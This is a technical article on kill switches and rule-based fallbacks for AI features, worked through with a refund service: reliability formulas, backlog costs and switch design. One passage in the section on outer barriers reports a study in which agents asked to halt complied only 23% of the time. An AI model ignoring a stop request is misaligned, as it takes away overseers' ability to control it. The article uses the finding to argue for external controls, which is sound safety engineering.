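|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop has already refunded this item | Refuse | Duplicate | No model score | 50 |
| 2 | Delivery was more than 30 days ago, and the customer did not tick "faulty" | Refuse | Too late | No model score | 100 |
| 3 | The warehouse has scanned the returned item, and the refund is $100 or less | Approve | Returned | No model score | 350 |
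| 4 | Anything else, including a request with missing data | Send to staff | Needs review | No model score | 500 |

Some programs store an empty date as 1 January 1970, and rule 2 would then refuse a customer whose delivery date is missing. The program should check that the date exists before it applies the rule.

The fallback's output has the same fields as the model's, so the payment system can read it without changes in an emergency. The shop should not put a number in the score field. If the model's scores run from 0 for no risk to 100 for high risk, a zero would make every customer look safe. At Cloudflare, where low scores meant bots, a zero could make every visitor look like a bot.

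Stripe uses separate labels for different kinds of missing score. "Not assessed" covers, among others, payments from businesses that have opted out of its fraud assessment, while "unknown" means that an error stopped the evaluation. Both of Stripe's example records lack a numerical score. The distinction would help the shop's engineers tell whether a score is missing because someone used the kill switch or because something has broken.

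Every program that reads the score must be able to handle the new value. When Stripe changed the risk levels in its card-issuing service, replacing "high" with "highest" in one field and adding "low", it classed the update as a breaking change, one that can stop customers' existing software from working properly. Stripe's *Updates risk levels for Issuing Authorizations to use standard values* (2025) warned that software that didn't handle the new values might evaluate risk less accurately. Suppose the refund service holds any payment with a score above 70. In some programming languages, comparing "no model score" with 70 gives "false", so the payment goes through. In others, the program stops with an error. The shop should add the value and test it while the model is still running.

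### Working out the backlog

The rules settle 500 requests an hour and pass another 500 to staff, who can handle 240. The queue therefore grows by 260 an hour and reaches 1,040 after four hours. A customer who joins at that point waits about 4 hours and 20 minutes if staff take requests in order. Once the model returns, staff receive their usual 200 requests an hour, so they can clear 40 an hour from the queue. Clearing it takes 26 hours, or six and a half hours for every hour the model was off.

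The shop could avoid the queue by adding a rule before rule 4 that approves any refund of $20 or less. Suppose 300 of the 500 requests qualify, with an average value of $12. Staff then receive 200 an hour and still have spare capacity. If 10% of the low-value requests are unjustified, the shop wrongly pays 30 refunds an hour, totaling $360.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the model is off. Over a four-hour shutdown and the 26 hours of recovery, the queue averages 520 customers, so customers wait 15,600 hours between them. At $0.50 an hour, that costs $7,800. Here are the same calculations for other lengths:

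| Time without the model | Queue at the end | Time to clear it | Cost of waiting | Cost of approving low-value refunds instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 130 | 3.25 hours | $122 | $180 |
| 1 hour | 260 | 6.5 hours | $488 | $360 |
| 4 hours | 1,040 | 26 hours | $7,800 | $1,440 |
| 24 hours | 6,240 | 156 hours | $280,800 | $8,640 |

The cost of waiting rises with the square of the shutdown's length, because a longer shutdown makes the queue larger and slower to clear. The wrong refunds cost a fixed amount per hour. The two options cost the same for a shutdown of about 44 minutes, so the shop should keep the extra rule ready but use it only if it expects the model to be off for longer than that.

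The rule still helps if the shop turns it on late. After four hours, about 624 of the 1,040 waiting requests would qualify. Approving them would cost about $750 in unjustified refunds. Staff could clear the other 416 in just over ten hours once the model was back. If the shop trusts the model again, it could also send the waiting requests through the model.

The rule is easy to exploit once people know about it. The shop could allow each customer one automatic refund every 90 days and cap the total at $4,500 an hour, somewhat above the expected $3,600. Requests over the cap would go to staff. A group of fraudsters could then take at most $4,500 an hour, but they could also use up the cap and push honest customers back into the queue.

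The shop faces a harder limit if it guarantees customers an answer within 24 hours. Staff handle 240 requests an hour, so they can keep that promise only while the queue is below 5,760. Without the extra rule, the queue passes that point after about 22 hours. In a suspension as long as the one in June 2026, it would pass 100,000, and staff with spare capacity for 40 requests an hour would need more than three months to clear it.

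## Calculating whether a fallback improves reliability

A fallback and its switch are extra software that can fail. Adding them may therefore increase or decrease a service's reliability, and a short calculation shows which.

### The formula

A service's unavailability is the share of requests it fails to answer. Call the main path's unavailability *u*. When that path fails, the fallback works with probability *c*, which engineers call its coverage, so *u* × (1 − *c*) of all requests lose both paths. The switch and the fallback also cause failures of their own while the model is healthy. For example, a program might crash because it can't read the switch's setting. If *s* is the unavailability they cause, the total is

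*U* = *u*(1 − *c*) + *s*

Without a fallback, the total would be *u*, so the fallback reduces the total by *uc* − *s*. It helps only if *s* is less than *uc*.

Suppose a model is unavailable 1% of the time, the fallback's coverage is 90%, and *s* is 0.05%. The fallback leaves 0.1% of requests unanswered and the switch adds 0.05%, so the total falls from 1% to 0.15%, a nearly sevenfold improvement. Now suppose the model is unavailable only 0.1% of the time, and a neglected fallback works half the times the service needs it. The fallback leaves 0.05% of requests unanswered and the switch adds 0.05%, so the total is still 0.1%, and the operator has maintained a second path without improving reliability. Over 90 days, an *s* of 0.05% comes to 65 minutes of downtime, which one botched change to a flag could cause.

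Providers publish figures that give a rough idea of *u*. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, in early September 2026 OpenAI reported that its APIs (the interfaces that other companies' software calls) had been available 99.94% of the time over 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.5% for its own. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | *u* | *c* | *s* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
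| Unreliable model, good fallback | 1% | 90% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Reliable model, neglected fallback | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's API, good fallback | 0.5% | 90% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's APIs, good fallback | 0.06% | 90% | 0.05% | 0.056% |

On these figures, a good fallback removes four-fifths of the downtime for a customer of Anthropic and hardly any for a customer of OpenAI.

An operator's own *u* may be much higher than the published one. OpenAI warns that its figures are aggregates across all customers, models and types of error. Providers may also give less weight to outages that affect only some users. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula, used by OpenAI among others, that counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. All 25 outages that Anthropic logged for its API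 between July 2023 and August 2024 were partial. They lasted 1,675 minutes in total, which the formula reduces to 502. A customer whose requests failed throughout would have had more than three times the downtime that the formula counts.

Average uptime figures also don't reflect the loss of a single model. The 90 days before 4 September 2026 include the whole suspension of Fable 5, yet Anthropic's 99.5% uptime for that period implies only about 11 hours of downtime. For software that could call only Fable 5, *u* was about 21% over the same period. An operator should therefore calculate *u* from its own logs and consider long withdrawals separately from ordinary outages.

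Coverage is harder to estimate, partly because it depends on what counts as an answer. In the refund service, the four rules settle 500 of the 1,000 requests an hour and staff settle 240, so 74% of customers get a prompt answer and the rest join a growing queue. If the software switches to the fallback correctly nine times out of ten and otherwise answers nobody, coverage is 0.9 × 0.74, or about 67%. The extra rule that approves refunds of $20 or less prevents the queue and raises coverage to 90%.

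### Amazon's case against fallbacks

AWS's general advice to avoid fallbacks goes back to Jacob Gabrielson, one of its senior engineers. His article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019) explains why Amazon almost never uses them. It grew out of his internal essay *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), and both distinguish services that always behave the same way from services that behave quite differently when something goes wrong.

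Gabrielson's first complaint is that fallbacks are hard to test. An engineer can simulate a failure of a program's main path, but a real failure often involves several machines and a heavy load at the same time, and tests seldom reproduce that combination.

Because fallbacks rarely run, they also decay without anyone noticing. *Modes Considered Harmful* asks the reader to imagine an employee who will be fired unless he can run a vital job on an old mainframe within 30 minutes. He would feel fairly safe if the job last ran three minutes ago, but if it last ran six months ago, he might expect to be fired. In that time a disk may have filled up or a configuration file may have vanished, and the people who wrote the code will probably have forgotten how it works.

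A fallback can add load when the system is already failing. Even writing an error message to a log can do this. Logging adds almost no load when one request in a million fails, but if every request fails, the messages can overwhelm the disk.

A service usually doesn't use its backup method all the time because the backup is slower or can handle less work, and it has the same limits in an emergency.

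According to Gabrielson's article for AWS, Amazon's retail website showed up-to-date shipping speeds beside its products around 2001, sometimes 25 or more to a page. Each web server looked up the speeds in a supply chain database, which couldn't keep up, so the team added a cache, a separate program on each web server that stored recent answers. As a fallback, if the cache failed, the web server queried the database directly.

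The fallback worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The web servers' processes were stuck waiting for it, so the whole website went down. Amazon's fulfilment centres, where staff pack and ship orders, relied on the same database, and they stopped work worldwide until engineers fixed the problem. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages without shipping speeds.

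The team had built the cache because the database couldn't handle all the traffic, but the fallback sent all the traffic to the database when every cache failed. Simulating the failure of one cache would not have exposed the mistake, because the database could handle the extra load from one web server. In the formula, coverage was close to 100% when a single cache failed and zero when they all did, and falling back caused a far larger outage.

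Gabrielson recommends several alternatives:

- Make the main path more reliable, for example by moving to a database with better availability.
- Return the error and let the calling program handle it, perhaps by trying again.
- Send data out before anyone needs it. Amazon delivers security credentials to its rented servers in advance, and they stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the delivery system fails.
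- Run both paths all the time and treat their answers as equally valid, which turns the fallback into failover.
- Watch retries, because a program that seldom needs them can enter an untested state when it suddenly makes thousands.

Gabrielson doesn't rule out fallbacks entirely. If an airport's display boards fail, someone has to write the flights on whiteboards, even though that is slow and error-prone, because passengers still have to find their gates. When software needs a fallback for the same kind of reason, he advises running the fallback in production as often as possible, until it is as predictable as the main path.

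### How far the argument applies to models

For a model, most of these alternatives amount to keeping spare copies and switching to another when one fails, which suits the most common kind of outage. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. All but six affected a single endpoint, so another endpoint could in principle often have taken the traffic, but rerouting resolved only seven incidents, while 44 needed an urgent change to code or settings.

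Another copy does not help if it has the same fault. In the same study, 25 incidents came from the way engineers had configured a model, and a second copy with the same settings would have failed too. Ranganathan and colleagues also report that in May a quarter of incidents took more than about 49 hours to bring under control. These figures cover technical failures at one provider. They do not cover a model that runs perfectly but has started to make bad decisions, or one that a government has ordered off the market. In those cases every copy is unusable.

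A firm that rents its model can do little to improve the main path either. It can return an error and ask customers to try again later, but that would have helped little during the nineteen days of the June suspension. It could prepare answers in advance, but an order to turn all AI off might cover those too. Its realistic choice is often between a fallback and no service, as it is for the airport.

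The shop also has a better answer to Gabrielson's question about why it doesn't use the backup all the time. Its refund rules can't interpret a customer's message, so they are less capable than the model, but they are no less likely to run. They need some order records and a form, and they can work on the shop's own machines without a provider. Direct queries to Amazon's database had the opposite weakness, because the answers were fine but there were too many to produce.

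Even a local fallback can send more work to a shared resource, so the shop should check for this before relying on one. Rule 3 looks up returned items in the warehouse's records, but at 1,000 requests an hour that means one lookup every 3.6 seconds, which any database can handle. The shop's staff, however, get more requests than they can settle when the model is off. A fallback can overload their queue as it did Amazon's database, so the shop should treat any rule that sends requests to staff as added load.

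The objections about testing and decay apply in full. Suppose the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60 and updates the model's instructions but forgets to change rule 2. The mistake has no effect until someone turns the model off, perhaps a year later, and the rules begin rejecting valid refund requests.

Retries can also stop a fallback from running. Suppose the refund program tries the model three times, waiting 30 seconds each time, before it uses the rules. Each request then occupies the program for at least 90 seconds, so if 1,000 requests arrive an hour, about 25 are waiting at any moment. If the program can handle only 20 at once, it falls further and further behind, even though the rules could have settled each request in a fraction of a second. A manual switch avoids this by skipping the model.

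### Why two paths can fail together

Coverage is the chance that the fallback works *given that the main path has failed*. Running the rules on an ordinary day and counting how often they work will probably overstate it, because whatever broke the main path may have broken the fallback too.

Suppose the rules work 99% of the time in routine tests, but a fifth of the model path's failures come from the order database, which the rules also need. Coverage is then about 0.8 × 0.99, or 79%. With a *u* of 1% and an *s* of 0.05%, the service is unavailable 0.26% of the time. Using the 99% from routine tests as the coverage would give 0.06%.

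Programs can fail together even when they share no equipment. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the software takes a majority vote. Supporters of the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Under that assumption, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases should fail together once in a million.

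Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from a single specification for a missile defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

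Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students made the same mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student accounted for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities shared faults.

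Knight and Leveson said that their result came from one small application and did not show that N-version programming was useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of inaccuracy. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, there is little reason to expect them to be more independent than the students' were.

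Hard cases alone can make a model and its rule-based fallback fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 5% of refund requests are hard, and the model and the rules each fail on 20% of those and never on the rest. Each fails on 1% of all requests, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01%. If their failures are independent only among the hard requests, both fail on 5% × 20% × 20%, or 0.2%, of all requests, which is 20 times as high.

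Outages at different providers may be linked as well. Over the 90 days Notebookcheck examined, ChatGPT was down for roughly 467 minutes and claude.ai for 778. If the outages were independent, they would be expected to overlap for about three minutes. On 3 September alone, incidents logged by OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped for 78 minutes, and xAI's chatbot, Grok, failed within hours of them. This evidence comes from only one afternoon, and a logged incident can mean a raised error rate rather than a complete outage. No provider had confirmed a common cause. Notebookcheck found no record to support the popular theory that a Microsoft data centre was to blame, but notes that customers can rarely tell from outside which infrastructure two providers share.

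### A complex channel with a simple backup

Failures aren't independent, so an engineer can't normally multiply two failure rates to get the rate for the pair. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found that an engineer can do something close to this in a special case, which involves the same kind of pairing as Simplex.

The work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no mistakes. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. Either system could shut down the reactor alone.

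Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the complex channel A and the simple one B. For A, they use the ordinary measure, the probability *p*A that it fails on a given demand (an occasion when the reactor has to shut down). For B, they instead estimate the probability *p*B that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail. They call a channel with no such fault "perfect".

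If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, the authors assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The system therefore fails only when A fails on a demand and B is imperfect, and the probability of this is at most

*p*A × *p*B

The multiplication is valid because B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design. A may be more likely to fail on a harder demand, but the demand doesn't change whether B is perfect. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates is not generally valid because both can rise on the same demands, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with student-written programs showed.

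In practice nobody knows *p*A or *p*B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about one can spread to the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a separate probability, *C*, for faults common to both channels, and assume that the system always fails if there is one. With *P*A and *P*B as the assessor's estimates, the bound becomes approximately

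*C* + *P*A × *P*B

They consider 1 in 100,000 a plausible value for *C* in a well-designed safety system, 1 in 1,000 for *P*A, and 1 in 100 for *P*B. Multiplying *P*A by *P*B gives 1 in 100,000, and adding *C* means the system fails on at most about 2 demands in 100,000. A alone would fail on 100 in 100,000. Reducing *P*B a hundredfold would only lower the total to 1.01 in 100,000, because the faults common to A and B would remain.

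The result holds only under strict conditions. Either channel must be able to put the system into a safe state without the other, and they must share very little machinery. B must be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, ideally with a mathematical proof. If B fails even once in its final testing, developers can no longer claim it is perfect and have to replace the whole channel. There must also be evidence that *C* is small. A later paper, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" backup, but an assessor's beliefs about the two channels can still depend on each other.

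A refund service as a whole doesn't meet these conditions. It has no safe state like a reactor's shutdown, since refusing or delaying a refund also does harm. Its rules normally wait for someone to throw the switch, whereas both of Sizewell's systems monitored the reactor constantly. But the shop can apply the result to a narrow danger, such as refunding the same item twice. Suppose the model approves 1% of duplicate claims, and a few lines of code check every payment against past refunds and can block it. If the engineers estimate a 1% chance that this code has a fault, and a 0.1% chance of a fault common to both, such as bad order records, then at most about 0.11% of duplicates get through. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the records, so the shop should focus on improving them.

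A second channel can also act when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled several times in May 1997. A monitoring system was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as evidence of a fault in the aircraft's data connections. When the aircraft really did roll that fast, the monitor triggered an automatic reset, as specified, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. An automatic switch with a badly chosen threshold would add to *s* in the same way, most likely when the service was already under strain.

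### Availability and correctness

The formula counts every answer as a success, whether or not it is correct. During the 2019 outage at the Canadian processor, Visa's fixed rules declined every transaction, but the formula would rate that fallback as perfectly reliable because it answered each one.

The refund shop would see a milder version of this problem. With the model on, it answers 1,000 requests an hour and gets eight wrong, if staff make no mistakes. With the model off and the low-value rule in place, it still answers all 1,000 but wrongly pays about 30. If someone turned the model off by mistake and left it off for a day, the shop would make 528 extra errors, but a chart of availability would still show 100%.

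The formula can also underestimate a fallback's benefit. A model that answers promptly but badly has a *u* of zero, so the formula implies that no fallback could improve on it. The operator could count wrong answers as failures along with missing ones, and define coverage as the chance that the fallback answers correctly when the model doesn't. The calculation then works for both kinds of failure, provided someone notices the wrong answers, weighs the harm they do, and uses the switch. It's simpler to track the share of requests answered and the share answered correctly, and to require a fallback to meet a minimum on each.

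### The cost of keeping two paths

A fallback costs money even in a year when nobody uses it. For the refund service, the main costs are:

- **Double changes.** Each change to the refund policy means editing and testing both the rules and the model's instructions.
- **More combinations.** Ten features with independent on-off switches can be in 1,024 different states, and engineers can't test them all.
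- **Spare capacity.** The staff's 40 spare requests an hour are equivalent to just over three of the 20 employees.
- **Upkeep.** Someone has to maintain the switch, the computers that run the rules, and the alarms for both.
- **Practice.** Staff need paid time to practise on routine cases.
- **Exposure to fraud.** If the rules are more lenient than the model, criminals have a reason to attack the model and force the shop onto the rules.

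The operator can compare these costs with the time the fallback saves. At the *u* of 0.5% that Anthropic's figure implies, with 90% coverage and an *s* of 0.05%, the fallback saves 0.4% of the year, or 35 hours. At OpenAI's 0.06%, it saves about 21 minutes, which wouldn't justify much upkeep. But a suspension like June's lasts about 450 hours. If the shop expects one every ten years and couldn't move to another model, a fallback with 90% coverage would save an average of about 40 hours a year from suspensions alone.

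## Building the switch

A kill switch can be a single line of code that reads a setting and skips the model when the setting is off. A dependable switch needs a few more parts to handle answers already on their way back, servers that miss the change to the setting, and engineers who can't log in to make it.

### One gateway and two checks

The gateway that blocks unregistered models can also stop registered ones, because every call to a provider already passes through it. Models that run inside a program don't use the network, so engineers should wrap them in a shared function that checks the switch first. Programs should also read stored model output through that function. In the refund service, the rule that holds risky refunds should use it to get last night's fraud scores instead of reading the table directly.

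The gateway can refuse a call, but it cannot determine what the calling program should do instead. The program therefore also checks the switch immediately before the call and uses its fixed rules if the model is off.

The program has to check the switch again when the model's answer arrives. Suppose a shop's refund model takes five seconds to answer, and an engineer turns it off two seconds into a call. The program checked the switch before the call, so without a second check it would act on an answer from a model the shop no longer trusts.

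Even if the program checks the switch again after the model answers, it can accept a bad answer. Suppose a slow call lasts a minute, and in that minute the engineer turns the model off, restores its earlier instructions and turns it back on. The program finds the switch on and accepts an answer that the model wrote under the bad instructions. A version number prevents this. Every change to the switch raises the number by one, and the program discards the answer to any call that began under an older number.

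```
function decide_refund(request):
    before = local_switch()              # this server's own copy
    if off(before, request):
        return rules(request)
    answer = gateway.call("refund-decision", request)
    after = local_switch()
    if answer.failed or off(after, request) or after.version != before.version:
        return rules(request)
    answer.version = before.version
    return answer

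function off(switch, request):
    return switch is missing
        or switch.everything == "off"
        or switch.feature["refund-decision"] == "off"
        or switch.model["refund-model"] == "off"
        or switch.customer[request.customer] == "off"

function carry_out(decision):
    in one database transaction:
        if decision.from_model and decision.version != stored_version():
            decision = rules(decision.request)
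        record(decision)
```

The last function runs in the payment system and compares the decision's number with one in the payment database. The operator's command updates the database number at the same time as the switch. The comparison and the payment form a single transaction, so the number can't change between them. A server that doesn't receive the shutdown command can keep calling the model, but the payment system won't pay out based on the model's answers.

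Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the same two parts to withdraw an AI agent's authority. They call the number an epoch and the check at the point of action a fence. In their tests, two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only moved to a new epoch all let through an already scheduled action. Runs with both parts rejected it, including one with an out-of-date process. The test suite is small and their own, but the result is what you'd expect from the logic. The extra check needn't be slow. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, measured a delay of about a millisecond per write for a gate that approves each action before it happens.

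With a single version number, any change to the switch discards every answer in progress, even if the change affects only one customer. The refund model handles 800 requests an hour at five seconds each, so about one answer is in progress on average and the waste is trivial. A service that made 1,000 calls of that length every second would send 5,000 requests to its fallback at once, so it should keep a separate version number for each feature.

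### A second barrier outside the application

A developer can forget the checks or get them wrong, so the operator also needs a way to stop calls without relying on the application's code, such as revoking the key that identifies the gateway to the provider or blocking the network route between them. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, argues that a stop must rest on controls the agent can't change or get around. Asking the model to stop is much less reliable. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents that received a request to halt complied 23% of the time, while a barrier outside the model stopped all 120 runs.

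Operators usually revoke a key through the provider's website, which may be down during the same incident. On 25 July 2026, a faulty configuration update at OpenAI disrupted both logins and the platform that serves its API customers, in two periods totalling 85 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). Cloud companies' permission systems can fail too. DarwinCX's *AWS outage affecting some Darwin services* quotes AWS as saying that its October 2025 outage also caused problems for IAM, which controls who may do what in a customer's account.

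A firewall on the operator's own network avoids both problems. It should refuse connections rather than silently drop them, because otherwise each request has to time out before the software can fall back to the rules.

Another approach is to give the gateway keys that expire. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials for agents. If the shop's key lasts 15 minutes and a separate program renews it, stopping the renewals cuts off new calls within 15 minutes, even if nobody can reach the provider. But a fault in the renewal program would also cut off a working model. Such faults add to *s*, the failures that the switch causes, in the reliability formula.

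The outer barrier is crude because the application receives only errors. It must respond to them by using the rules instead of continuing to retry. Staff should normally set the switch first, then use the outer barrier if the provider's usage report still shows calls. Neither control can undo an action an agent has already begun.

### Scope and precedence

The switch in the pseudocode has four levels. A fifth level stops the model from using tools, which are the functions it uses to act on other systems. This level belongs in the payment check.

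| Scope | What it stops in the refund service | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Routing, refund decisions and fraud scores | An order covers all AI, or nobody knows which model is at fault | Healthy features stop too |
| One feature | Refund decisions, whichever model makes them | One feature gives bad answers | Other features may use the same faulty model |
| One model | Every path that uses that model | The provider withdraws or changes it | The software may switch to another model with the same fault |
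| One customer | The model's decisions for that customer | The fault comes from that customer's data | Other customers may have the same problem |
| Tools only | Payments that the model starts | Its advice is still useful but its actions aren't safe | Staff have to carry out every action themselves |

tianpan.co's *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy* argues for separate switches by customer and by operation, since a fault rarely affects everyone equally. If a damaged search index gives one company's staff wrong answers, the operator can turn the model off for that company alone.

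The model should run only if every level that applies to a request is on. In ordinary software, a specific setting often overrides a general one. If the switch worked that way, an engineer might turn the refund model on for one test customer in March and forget about it. When someone turned everything off in June, that customer's refunds would still go through the model.

The rule makes it slightly harder to bring a model back. An engineer who wants to start with 1% of customers can't simply turn the model on for them, because the general "off" still applies. She has to turn it off for the other 99% first, then lift the general setting. If she lifts the general setting first, every customer gets the model at once.

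Critics of kill switches say that stopping everything can do more harm than the incident. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the analytics vendor ThoughtSpot, says that most large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services. Turning them all off because one agent misbehaves would halt work across the business. The piece recommends withdrawing that agent's keys and access and leaving the rest alone. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is nearly impossible to build today, and likened it to shutting down the internet worldwide.

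Both were responding partly to proposals for switches that governments or developers would control. A firm's own switch is much easier to build, but the objection about cost still applies. Suppose the model that summarises customers' histories for the help desk develops a fault that costs the shop $50 an hour. Turning off every model would also put refunds on the fixed rules. If those include the rule that approves small refunds, their mistakes cost $360 an hour, compared with $200 for the working refund model, so the shop would lose an extra $160 an hour on refunds to save $50 on summaries.

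The case for a global switch is strongest when nobody knows which model is at fault. Let *F* be the hourly cost of the fault and *G* the hourly cost of stopping the healthy features. Either cost runs until the fault is found, so turning everything off is cheaper whenever *F* is greater than *G*, however long the search takes. If the shop is losing $1,800 an hour and stopping the healthy features would cost $160 an hour, it should turn everything off at once and restore the healthy models as engineers rule them out. A hospital whose models help to read scans might find that *G* is far higher than *F* and leave them running while it looks for the fault.

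To obey an order that covers all AI, an operator also needs the global switch. The operator could turn off each model separately, but would probably miss some.

### Getting the setting to every server

Propagation time is the time from setting the switch until the last running copy of the software obeys it. Cloudflare says a new setting reaches 90% of its servers within seconds, but that figure doesn't include the time the other 10% take. If the shop's model was losing $1,800 an hour across all its servers, and a tenth of them kept using it with no payment check to stop them, the shop would still lose $180 an hour.

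The setting should have its own small store. Each server keeps a copy in memory and reads that, because if every request queried the store, a slow store would slow every refund. *Configuration management in the distributed cloud* (2024) describes a Facebook system that handles thousands of changes and trillions of checks a day. Reading a local copy is the only practical choice at that rate.

Servers can get changes by polling or by push. With polling, each server requests the latest setting from the store at regular intervals. If 50 servers each poll every 30 seconds, the store handles fewer than two requests a second, and a change takes up to 30 seconds to arrive. With push, each server keeps a connection open and the store sends changes over it immediately. Facebook chose push because push scales better, though the company sends large files another way.

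With push delivery, a server whose connection has failed looks much like one that has no changes to receive. LaunchDarkly, which stores and distributes feature flags for other companies, had a fault like this on 10 July 2026. It told customers that servers that had tried to connect between 9:11 and 11:42am might receive no more changes until they were restarted (LaunchDarkly, 2026). Some had logged "giving up permanently". The company was still giving customers instructions three days later. A customer who missed them could have turned off a model in the control panel while some servers kept calling it.

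Polling can back up push. LaunchDarkly's *Flag delivery errors in Streaming API* (2026) describes a fault on 26 August in which new push connections had trouble for 12 minutes, while existing ones were unaffected and fewer than 1% of polling requests failed. After a much longer outage in October 2025, LaunchDarkly said its software would switch to polling automatically whenever push was unavailable. A team that builds its own switch could use push for speed and also have each server poll once a minute. Each server should also report the version number it is using, so staff can see which servers are out of date.

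Engineers have to decide in advance what a server does when it can't read the setting. During the July outage, according to LaunchDarkly's *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026), customers' software should have used the last known value if it had saved one, and otherwise a value written in the code. The refund service could follow a similar plan:

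| Server's situation | What it does |
|---|---|
| It can read the store | Follows the current setting |
| It can't read the store but has a copy in memory | Keeps following that copy and raises an alarm |
| It has just restarted and has a copy on disk | Follows the copy on disk until it can read the store |
| It has just restarted and has no copy | Uses the fixed rules |

A stricter design would turn the model off whenever the local copy was more than a few minutes old. Suppose the store is down for 12 hours. Under the stricter design, the rules would handle refunds for nearly all of that time, which costs about $1,900 at $160 an hour. If servers keep their last setting instead, the model could develop a fault while nobody can change the switch. Suppose a fault that costs $1,800 an hour starts once in every 1,000 hours. The chance of one starting during the outage is about 1.2%. It would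 run for six hours on average and cost $10,800, so the expected loss is about $130. On these figures the shop should keep the last setting, especially as it can still use the outer barrier. If a model's mistakes can injure someone, the stricter design may be worth its cost.

The last row of the table protects against a less obvious failure. Suppose an engineer turns the refund model off at 2am, and the settings store goes down at 3am. At 4am the shop's hosting system replaces a broken server with a new one that has no saved copy of the setting. If the value in the code is "on", the new server starts calling the faulty model while the others use the rules. Setting it to "off" makes the new server start on the rules too. Making each server wait until it has read the setting would also prevent the failure, but then the shop couldn't start any servers while the store was down.

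### What the switch must not depend on

A switch is of little use if it fails in the same incident as the model, so it should not depend on the model, the service that the model has disrupted, or a login system that may be down.

Now that engineers use AI assistants for routine work, it is easy to overlook that the kill switch may depend on the same provider as the model it turns off. If the only person on call normally changes flags by asking an assistant, an outage at that provider disables both the model and the usual way of turning it off. A plain command that works from a terminal solves this.

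In June 2025, Google Cloud took about 40 minutes to use a switch it had already built. A policy update with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed the program that checks customers' requests. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google had included a "red-button" to turn off the part of the program at fault, but had not put the new code behind a feature flag. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. According to BTW Media's timeline, the button was ready to send out after about 25 minutes and reached every region after about 40. BTW Media notes that Google had to distribute it through the systems that were already failing.

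Login problems kept customers out of Cloudflare's dashboard during an outage in November 2025. Cloudflare later reported that its security systems had also kept its own engineers from the tools they needed, both in that outage and in another on 5 December. By May 2026 it had built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and emergency scripts to go with them.

An operator that rents its flag service faces the same risk. On the night of 19 October 2025, a failure at AWS's data centres in Virginia spread to LaunchDarkly, which runs on them. LaunchDarkly reported that, for almost 12 hours, affected customers would have been unable to log in or use its API to change a flag. As the company was recovering, one of its own changes sent traffic to an older system that had no saved answers. Customers' software retried so often that it overwhelmed the service, and at the worst point about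 99% of connections from customers' servers failed. A shop whose model and flags both came from companies in that region could have lost both at once.

The shop can reduce the risk by keeping an emergency copy of the switch somewhere else, such as in a small file that its servers read from a different hosting company. If either copy is set to "off", the model is off. Staff should reach the second copy with credentials that don't go through the usual login system, and the runbook should list who holds them.

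### The cost of a slow switch

GitLab had to release new code to remove Fable 5 in June. Its software picks a model for each feature from a file built into every release. According to GitLab's *AI Gateway*, changing that file requires a new release, which takes about 30 to 60 minutes, while overriding it takes about 2 to 5 minutes. To override the file, an engineer writes the new choice of model into Vault, a store for passwords and settings, then reruns the latest deployment job. The software reads the setting when it starts and uses it instead of the one in the file.

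This is failover, since each setting names another model. The example in the procedure moves chat and code generation from Google's cloud to Amazon's. A kill switch could work the same way if "use the fixed rules" were one of the choices.

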